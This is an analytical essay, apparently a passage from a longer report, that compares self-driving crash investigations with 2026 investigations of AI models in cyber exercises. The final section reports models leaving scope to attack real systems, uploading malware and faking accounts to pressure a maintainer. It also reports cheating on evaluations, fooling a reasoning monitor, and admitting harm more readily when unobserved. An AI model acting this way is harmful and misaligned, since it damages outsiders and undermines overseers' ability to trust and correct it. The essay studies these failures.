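The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever they could not automate, including watching the automation. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Operators also lose skills they don't practise, yet must take over in abnormal conditions, which demand the most skill.

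Uber's rules allowed 4.5 hours of sustained driving before a compulsory break. After the crash, the company required a break after two hours, which is still four times Bainbridge's limit.

More recent experiments support this concern. The NTSB cites a 2019 study in which people watched short clips of driving, half of which contained a hazard. They needed less than half a second of footage to reach 80% accuracy. In a 2022 experiment in which only 1% of clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. Emergencies are far rarer than that on real roads, although drivers also have longer to look.

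Studies on public roads have found that drivers do more tasks unrelated to driving when a Level 2 system is steering. In one carmaker's vehicles, drivers did considerably more of this with a later system that could steer for longer without interruption than with an earlier one. In another study, drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel took them off so often that they got a warning every 3.2 miles on average.

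It is less certain how far complacency explains the Tempe crash. The show started about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the operator's attention did not simply fade during the trip. She may have become complacent earlier, since she had completed the same loop 73 times and, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, had spent 152 hours in cars that were driving themselves. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". But people also look at phones in ordinary cars, and the record does not show whether she would have done so in her own car.

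Crash investigations also give a biased sample, because they examine only cases where the supervisor failed. In some of the near misses in NHTSA's Ford file, drivers braked in time.

### Gaze as a proxy for attention

Ford presumably wants to know whether a BlueCruise driver would notice a hazard, such as a stopped car. The system's steering-column camera measures this only indirectly, by tracking where the driver is looking.

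The software warns the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. If the driver ignores the warning, the warnings escalate and the car eventually brakes. But a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. A driver could therefore look away for just under five seconds, glance up and repeat, spending about 96% of the time looking elsewhere without getting a warning. At 75 mph, the car would travel nearly 170 metres between glances.

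The San Antonio driver, who was following directions to a charging station, showed a milder version of this pattern. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the console three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each glance he looked back at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It had warned him twice earlier in the final 30 seconds, and the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of those seconds.

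Euro NCAP sets a stricter standard for its top safety ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, or whose shorter looks away add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the ten-second limit, but another warning might not have helped, since he had already gone back to the console after two warnings. The stricter rule is also still a proxy for attention. Read literally, it would let a driver look away about four-fifths of the time without a warning, by looking at the road for two seconds whenever the count neared ten.

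The difference between a three-second and a five-second timer could have mattered in Tempe. A five-second timer would have expired about one second before impact, when the operator was already looking up. A three-second timer would have expired three seconds before impact, leaving her almost two seconds to begin the full braking needed to stop in time.

In Philadelphia, a shorter timer would have made no difference in the last five seconds before impact, because the camera system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators seated another driver in the same position in a similar Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone there, the system consistently classified him as looking at the road. The NTSB could not examine the Philadelphia driver's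 phone, and phone records show no call or text at the time, so the agency describes phone use only as likely.

She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol content at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. Ford did not design its camera system to detect impairment, so the system could still have classified her as attentive if she had put the phone away and looked at the stopped car.

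Sober drivers can also look at a hazard without acting. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track and then put a stationary car or a garbage bag in its path. Despite instructions about the system's limits, 21 of them crashed while looking at the object, so a gaze tracker would not have detected a problem. Some expected the car to deal with it.

Ford's camera was still an improvement on some earlier methods. In a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot used the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. It had detected force for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. The NTSB thinks it is better still to design the automation so that drivers stay involved, for example by letting them share the steering. Research it cites found that such systems hold the lane less precisely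 but keep drivers more engaged. However, this benefit requires hands on the wheel, and Ford sells BlueCruise as hands-free.

### The wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, about a month after Waymo filed its school-bus recall, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

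The car stopped, sent this agent a specific question and waited for the answer, so the agent did not have to watch a road for hours and spot a rare failure. The car had behaved correctly until the agent gave it the wrong information.

The NTSB has not reported what the agent could see or why they answered no. Five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

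Waymo's design let one agent's mistaken answer outweigh whatever had made the car stop. Suppose the software is 90% sure that a bus is signalling, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After an agent says no, there is still about a 16% chance that the bus is signalling (0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098)). Under the threshold formula, the car should stay put if passing a signalling bus is more than about five and a half times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. If a second agent independently said no, the chance would fall to about 0.4%, but two agents looking at the same poor image might make the same mistake.

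These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not published how confident Waymo's software was.

### Who or what failed in Tempe

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

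Safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation handles risk. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for operational safety. The head of operations also did that job but had no experience in safety management. The unit had a drug-testing policy but did not test the operator before or after the crash.

The order of the NTSB's causes fits an argument that the system matched its design and the person failed:

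1. Uber's design made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency, because the software was unfinished.
2. The software did what its engineers had specified, including waiting a second in which the operator could take over.
3. The operator knew what her job was. She had three weeks of training, and Uber had banned hand-held phones.
4. An attentive operator could probably have done the job in time.
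5. She watched a show instead.

On this view, only the operator departed from the design. Good evidence supports the first two premises, the calculations above support the fourth, and the streaming records and the video support the fifth. The third is slightly weaker than it looks because the NTSB found no record that the operator had signed the phone policy itself. However, she had signed a general agreement to follow the driver policies, and posters near the drivers' lounge repeated the ban.

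The opposing argument accepts nearly all of these facts but holds that the design contained a false assumption:

1. The design was safe only if operators paid attention dependably for hours.
2. People cannot do this, and researchers had known it for decades.
3. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones and had cameras that could have told it more.
4. Designers are responsible for a safeguard that they should know is unreliable.

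If Uber had fitted a radar that stopped working for a third of every trip, few people would say the system matched its design just because the radar's data sheet specified continuous operation. By the same reasoning, Uber's software and operator together were never the safe system its designers wanted.

The comparison is imperfect because an operator, unlike a radar, can choose to watch television. Vigilance research predicts that attention will drift, but not that a particular operator will break a phone ban. The two sides disagree mainly over whether the operator's behaviour was personal misconduct or a foreseeable result of the job, but it can be both. Drivers are responsible for speeding, for example, but road engineers still plan for many drivers to speed.

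An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but a second person in the car or a working gaze alarm might have done so too. It therefore makes sense to hold the operator responsible for her conduct and still count the reliance on her as a flaw in the specification. The second conclusion is more useful to engineers because a replacement operator would have had the same job.

The NTSB also directed its remedies at organisations, addressing its six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and the association of state motor vehicle administrators. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place". He accused Uber's managers of automation complacency too, because they had removed the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

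After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB found that these changes "begin to address" the problem. That qualified wording is reasonable because a second person can also become complacent.

### The moral crumple zone

Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges; prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence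 becomes a misdemeanour if she completes the probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

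Elish's term "moral crumple zone" only partly fits Vasquez. She could have braked at any time, so she had more control than the definition suggests. But she had no say in Uber's decisions to remove the second operator, switch off Volvo's emergency braking and give no alert during the one-second delay. The NTSB criticised those decisions at length, so she did not take all the blame, although she alone received a criminal penalty.

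Elish's argument also bears on the two Ford crashes. The NTSB found that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation system, and overreliance on the automation. The system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car contributed, as did that car's position in the lane, possibly because its driver was drunk. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from her phone, that stemmed from overreliance on and misuse of the automation. Her speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control also contributed.

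Neither probable-cause statement mentions the driver monitoring system, although the same report found that it did not effectively reduce distraction. Someone who read only the statements would learn that both drivers were distracted, but not that Ford's monitor had classified one as attentive and recorded the other as looking at the road. The San Antonio crash fits Elish's argument better than the Philadelphia crash, because the Philadelphia driver was drunk and travelling 27 mph over the limit, which is dangerous in any car.

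The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Austin incident. It could cite the remote agent's wrong answer, or a procedure that allowed the car to pass the bus on the basis of one wrong answer.

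## Finding out what went wrong and whether the fix worked

The NTSB can explain in outline why the Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus on 12 January, because it has the question the car sent and the answer the agent gave. Without them, it would have only video of a car that stopped and then set off again. In other cases, investigators have had anything from a nearly complete internal log to nothing.

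### What the cars recorded

Uber gave the NTSB a log of the last 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash. It records how the software classified the pedestrian, the path the software predicted for her and what the car planned to do. An outsider can use this log to estimate how much each of Uber's rules contributed to the crash.

The BlueCruise module in Ford's cars saved far less. It kept two seconds of data about the vehicle directly ahead in the Philadelphia crash and nothing from the San Antonio crash.

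Ford also had trouble finding out that its cars had crashed, and learned of one of the two crashes from an online forum. The NTSB found that the data Ford collects remotely from its cars do not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. No federal rule requires manufacturers to record what a partial automation system was doing. The agency concluded that, as a result, critical information remains "inconsistent and inaccessible" to police, investigators, regulators and carmakers.

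Limited storage is a weak reason for recording so little. Suppose a car tracks 100 objects and saves 50 numbers about each one (label scores, position, predicted path) ten times a second. At four bytes per number, 30 seconds of this is 6 megabytes, about as much as a couple of phone photos. Camera footage needs more room, and investigators may have little else to work from if the car uses an end-to-end network. Ensuring that the data survive a crash is harder. The San Antonio module, for example, may have lost power.

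### Why speed and braking data are not enough

When an automated car hits a stopped vehicle at full speed, its speed and braking record looks much the same whether the detector missed the vehicle, the detector's confidence score fell just below the threshold, or a rule made the car ignore the vehicle. These failures need different repairs, such as more night-time training images, a lower threshold or a new rule. To choose between them, investigators need the confidence score over time, the threshold in force, the action the planner chose and the exact software version.

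The same problem arises when a car does stop. According to Waymo, its cars set off again past school buses in autumn 2025 because the software had classified them as being in the way. The car in Austin on 12 January set off because a remote agent had given it a wrong answer. A camera on the bus would have recorded much the same thing in both cases.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo for the internal data that would distinguish such cases. For each incident, the agency wants video synchronised with the car's planned path and the paths the car predicted for other road users. If that does not explain the car's decision, Waymo must add views of whatever else influenced the decision.

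### What companies tell regulators

A detailed log is of little use to a regulator if the company describes the crash misleadingly. Cruise already had video of its robotaxi dragging the pedestrian when it met officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the San Francisco mayor's office the next day. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) summarises the law firm Quinn Emanuel's findings about those meetings. Cruise meant to play the whole video, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Its staff never said aloud that the car had dragged her, choosing to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video, because it was fixated on blaming the driver who had hit her first.

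Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise was paying, concluded that the company had not intentionally deceived regulators. That conclusion looks generous, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities regulator $112,500.

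The omission also hid the most important engineering evidence. A regulator who knew only about the first stop would have investigated the braking and would have had no reason to ask about the pull-over rule. That rule is still redacted in the public version of Exponent's report.

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system that was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing, or an ADS crash that caused only property damage of $1,000 or less. This reduces paperwork, but it also leaves out of the data some less serious crashes that could reveal a problem before it causes a death.

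The order works only if companies know about their crashes. The NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how many incidents they report and where they get their information, so NHTSA's data are probably incomplete. A company whose cars automatically report every airbag deployment may appear to have a worse record than one that relies on customer complaints.

The order does not cover traffic violations that do not end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect that prompted its recall, so NHTSA had to learn of the defect another way.

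### The school-bus repair

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to students who were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of the incident from a media report. It opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October.

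Waymo traced the problem to an interaction between two parts of its software. The software had long included features to stop the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

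Moving aside makes sense when a bus is trying to pull out, but not when its stop arm is out and children may be crossing. The features were not new, and Waymo says they had not caused this behaviour before. An engineer reviewing the new prediction method might have had no reason to think about school buses. Waymo does not say whether the method was learned from data.

If Waymo is right, its earlier mileage provides little evidence about this problem, because the fleet had already passed 100 million miles in July, before the August release. That also weakens NHTSA's inference from mileage that there had been earlier incidents. Koopman argues more broadly in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the violations were new, they undermine safety claims based on total mileage, because different software drove the earlier miles.

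Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in violations. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and by 17 November every affected car had it.

A week later Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district. Topka (2025) noted in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* that the district had documented 19 violations and wanted Waymo to stop driving when students were usually picked up and dropped off. She asked whether Waymo would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. According to Koopman, Waymo refused to stop driving at those times. It decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it, as number 25E084, on 10 December.

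In the recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the last from 14 November. That is fewer than the 19 violations Austin had already documented. Some violations may not have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause, which the fix would not have addressed.

The violations continued. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) puts the Austin district's count at 20 in early January. The 12 January incident followed, and another two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB. The agency is still investigating the Austin incidents.

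On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened the recall query, RQ26006. It wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, and that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public.

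### What "a majority" can show

A majority of incidents after the fix shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it does not show that the fix had no effect. The period after it was much longer. Allowing for holidays, schools were open for roughly nine weeks between the mid-September release and 17 November 2025, and for roughly 36 weeks between then and the opening of the query. Suppose NHTSA's count covers that whole period and that Waymo's cars met buses equally often throughout:

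| Share of violations after the fix | Change in violations per school week |
|---|---|
| 50% | Down by three-quarters |
| 80% | No change |
| 95% | Nearly five times as many |

"A majority" could mean any of these. Publicity may also have led people to report violations they would once have ignored, and the fleet was growing, so it probably encountered buses more often.

Waymo's reply has its own weaknesses. Citations are a proxy for violations, and the first violation that Waymo attributes to the defect did not lead to a citation. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Koopman points out that the Austin cases were discovered mainly because the district's buses carry enforcement cameras, while discovery in Atlanta depended on somebody noticing.

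Even so, if Austin's cameras kept working as before, several school months without a citation would be good evidence of an improvement. But because the improvement would have come about four months after the November update, a later software release, a change in remote assistance or different routes would explain it better than the update would.

### Closed freeway lanes and hand signals

Waymo had a similar problem with freeway construction zones. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents in spring 2026. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the May incidents to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

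Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and decided in June to issue a recall. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the update.

Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

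California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a lasting fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

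The 13 spring incidents happened on only three days. Every car runs similar software, so one closure that the software mishandles can lead to several incidents within hours. After a repair, the fleet might go for months without an incident only because no car has encountered another closure of that kind. Keeping the cars off freeways is a much more reliable remedy because it does not depend on the software recognising a closure, but it works only as long as the ban lasts.

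Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The short public description suggests that the car stopped following the instruction once it could no longer see the officer. If so, the software dropped information that was still valid, as Uber's did with its tracking history. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, but it is too early to tell whether the repair has worked.

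### Why a repaired problem can come back

The school-bus violations may have continued for several reasons.

**An incomplete rule.** The November 2025 update stopped the cars from prioritising clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. The June 2026 freeway update also changed which of two aims took priority. Repairs like these may leave other conflicts untouched. A driving system that had to balance 20 aims would have 190 pairs that could conflict (20 × 19 / 2), and each repair might settle only one. Waymo has not described its planner in enough detail to show whether it works this way.

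The repair may generalise poorly, working in situations like the ones Waymo tested but failing in others, such as when a car approaches a bus from an unusual angle or in low sun. Koopman expects end-to-end machine learning to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, although he does not claim that this caused the violations. The freeway recall supports this explanation more directly, since Waymo said that its cars had failed to recognise construction zones. The evidence for school buses is thin. The Austin car's uncertainty about whether the bus had active signals triggered a query, but the car had already stopped.

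**Human error at a distance.** The remote agent's wrong answer explains the 12 January incident. Nothing published shows how many others it explains.

A larger fleet encounters more school buses, so it will commit more violations even at the same rate. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, 46% more, although the later figure also includes its newer sixth-generation system. A larger fleet can explain a higher count of violations, but not why any particular car drove past a bus.

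For autumn 2025, the record supports the first explanation, with the qualification that a change in the predictions exposed the gap in the rule. For the period after the fix, it supports human error in one case and leaves the rest open. NHTSA asked in December 2025 for much of the information that would help:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Incomplete rule | The car's planned path and its reason for setting off in each incident after the fix |
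| Weak generalisation | How the software classified the bus, its lights and its stop arm, sorted by viewing angle, lighting and type of bus |
| Human error at a distance | Every remote-assistance exchange about a school bus, including those where the agent was right |
| More exposure | The number of stopped school buses the cars met under each software version |

The number of encounters would be especially useful, because dividing the number of violations by it would give a rate. That rate could also help settle whether Waymo's cars were already better than human drivers around school buses before the fix, as Waymo says, or perhaps ten times worse, as Koopman roughly estimates.

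Encounter counts would also make it possible to judge how strong the evidence from a clean record is. If the cars meet *N* stopped buses without a violation, and the encounters are independent, we can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/*N*. To show with that confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation. It would need more if many of them involved the same bus at the same stop, since those encounters would not be independent.

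Even a lower rate would not show which change had worked, because Waymo's November release also contained "other enhancements" to how its cars behave around school buses. Uber's simulation of its own fix likewise included unrelated changes. To test the repair on its own, Waymo could replay the recorded encounters through the old software with only the priority rule changed. It could then replay the later violations through the repaired software and examine why the car started moving.

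The original defect came from an update to the prediction method, which the existing rule then relied on. A future update could cause the same kind of problem even if the November repair worked. Waymo would therefore have to repeat its school-bus tests for every release, including those not meant to change how the cars behave around buses.

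## What the cases imply for overseeing more general AI systems

A car drives, but a general AI system, such as a language model sold as an assistant or software agent, takes on whatever task somebody describes to it. Some now work for hours with nobody watching. The case for applying the crash record to them has four steps:

1. Some of the harm in the driving cases came from gaps between what designers wanted and what they wrote, trained or tuned.
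2. The causes of those gaps are not peculiar to driving. They include proxies, false alarms that engineers see far more often than misses, fallbacks that assume a correct picture of the situation, and trust in a human monitor.
3. General AI systems have the same features.
4. People who oversee general AI systems should therefore look for these causes.

The first premise is true of only some cases. Uber's engineers wanted their car to avoid jaywalkers but wrote rules that made it lose track of one, and Cruise's post-collision rule made a car move with a person underneath. But in Philadelphia, the Ford apparently detected the stopped car too late for any rule to help. The public record doesn't establish why the San Antonio car failed to brake or why Teslas ran red lights.

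The second premise is easier to accept. People need proxies wherever they can't measure what they care about, and most alarms for a rare hazard will be false. Lisanne Bainbridge's explanation of why people are bad at supervising automation was mainly about industrial plants. A fallback also contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The function was meant to stop the plane's nose from rising too far, but it acted on one faulty sensor and pushed the nose down.

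The third premise needs evidence from general AI systems. Two investigations published in autumn 2026 provide some.

### Two investigations of general models

Both investigations concern tests of hacking skill in which a model must find hidden data in a practice network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic found that in all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it broke into real systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a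 security company's database.

The other investigation concerns a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

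Investigators in both cases used the one-change-at-a-time test described earlier for crashes. They replayed recorded runs until shortly before a harmful step, changed something the model had read, and let the runs continue with a simulator in place of the internet.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time during the incident. In replays of the incident, the model wrote that its target might be real about 11% of the time, rising to 88% when it had stronger evidence that the internet was real. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Anthropic calls this pattern "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

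*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's full results. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

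Anthropic got a more reassuring result from a single line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet. With that line, the model never went ahead with the upload by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since.

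Both organisations also built simulated scenarios to find out how common such behaviour was. Four models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both columns, but for the two newest models the rates differ between columns by factors of about 30 and 100. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither column is an estimate of how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

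The problem also extends beyond one company. In AISI's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and six of the eight models did so at least once.

These investigators could rerun the system hundreds of times, which the NTSB could not do for Tempe. They also had the model's reasoning in plain English, but that is weaker evidence than Uber's log, which recorded the path the software used for planning. A model's written reasoning may omit or misstate what led to an action. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to Claude's belief that its targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm twice as often (27% against 13%) when told that its operators would not read the answer.

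### How closely the causes match

Anthropic's incidents began with four sets of instructions, none of which listed the systems that were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed that a company with the same name as the fictional target must be part of the exercise. In replays that included clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A fuller specification would probably have helped Opus 4.7, much as Uber's car might have done better if its software had allowed for bicycles crossing midblock. But Mythos 5 often continued even after AISI had supplied the missing information.

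Developers of general AI systems use test scores as one proxy for skill. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It said models had searched the internet for solutions or probed the testing software for the answer.

A model's written reasoning can also become a proxy for what the model is doing. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted the model's written statement that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Ford's camera similarly classified a driver as attentive because his eyes kept returning to the road.

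The closest parallel with the driving cases is the handling of false alarms. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked. The second left them out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic released it, but now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Users are annoyed every day by a model that gives up too early, but testing may never reveal that a model would attack a stranger's computer. Uber and Ford faced the same imbalance between needless braking and fatal misses.

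The models' restraint also depended on understanding the situation correctly. Mythos 5 wrote that it would abort if it met genuine-looking identity checks, but that safeguard was useless if the model explained away every sign that a check was genuine. An internal Anthropic model did stop when it concluded that its target was real, but in most replays of that run it carried on attacking.

The crash cases match the AI incidents least closely on the role of the human monitor. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and neither Anthropic's nor AISI's investigation attributed the incidents to a monitor who lost concentration. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, while Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records. The inattention seen in Tempe is more likely to arise in products that ask users for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an automatic check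 that asks the user for approval after it blocks three actions in a row. If nearly all such requests turn out to be harmless, users may start approving them without reading them.

### The comparison's supporters and critics

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who advised NHTSA on safety, draws the comparison in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argues that automated cars and language models both make statistical guesses from training data, and offers five lessons:

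- Human error moves from the driver to the people who write the code.
- Failures are hard to predict.
- Estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty.
- AI needs maintenance as the world changes.
- A system can cause trouble at a scale that tests of one unit miss.

Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, applies the same list to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

The crash record supports her first lesson, and the 2026 incidents support the last. Her example of the last is about 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection to the operations centre and blocked traffic. In the 2026 incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. Copies of one system tend to make the same mistake, so four runs are not four independent checks.

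Cummings's third lesson needs revising. She argued in 2023 that language models can't assess whether their estimates are good enough. But Mythos 5 could judge most of the evidence correctly when it saw each piece separately and, when asked, could often say that an attack would harm someone. It failed to act on those judgements during a long task. Better information or a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily correct that failure.

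Some writers accept part of the comparison but draw different conclusions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and favour building resilience, including through incident reporting. On their view, lessons from cars should transfer well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that people would get no second attempt after losing control of an AI much smarter than themselves. Crash investigation makes later cars safer, which only works if people are still able to build them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, investigating AI failures can still help with ones like those of 2026, but it can't be the main protection against losing control of such an AI.

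### Written rules and better perception

The main limit of the comparison is that engineers wrote most of the faulty rules by hand. Uber's one-second delay, Ford's speed cut-off and Cruise's pull-over look like ordinary engineering errors. The crashes are good evidence about how organisations specify and test safety functions, but they show little about whether training gives a system aims that nobody intended. The best evidence here about learned behaviour comes from the AI incidents, and even there the cause is uncertain. Anthropic looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning in its training data and found no definitive one.

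The two kinds of error can still combine. Anthropic's employees chose which exercises to train Mythos 5 on, and that choice probably contributed to the behaviour it learned. Examining such choices is a practical place to start, even when nobody can read the learned behaviour in the network's weights.

A second objection is that better perception would have prevented much of the harm. In Uber's simulation, the later software labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. By analogy, more capable models might make fewer dangerous mistakes.

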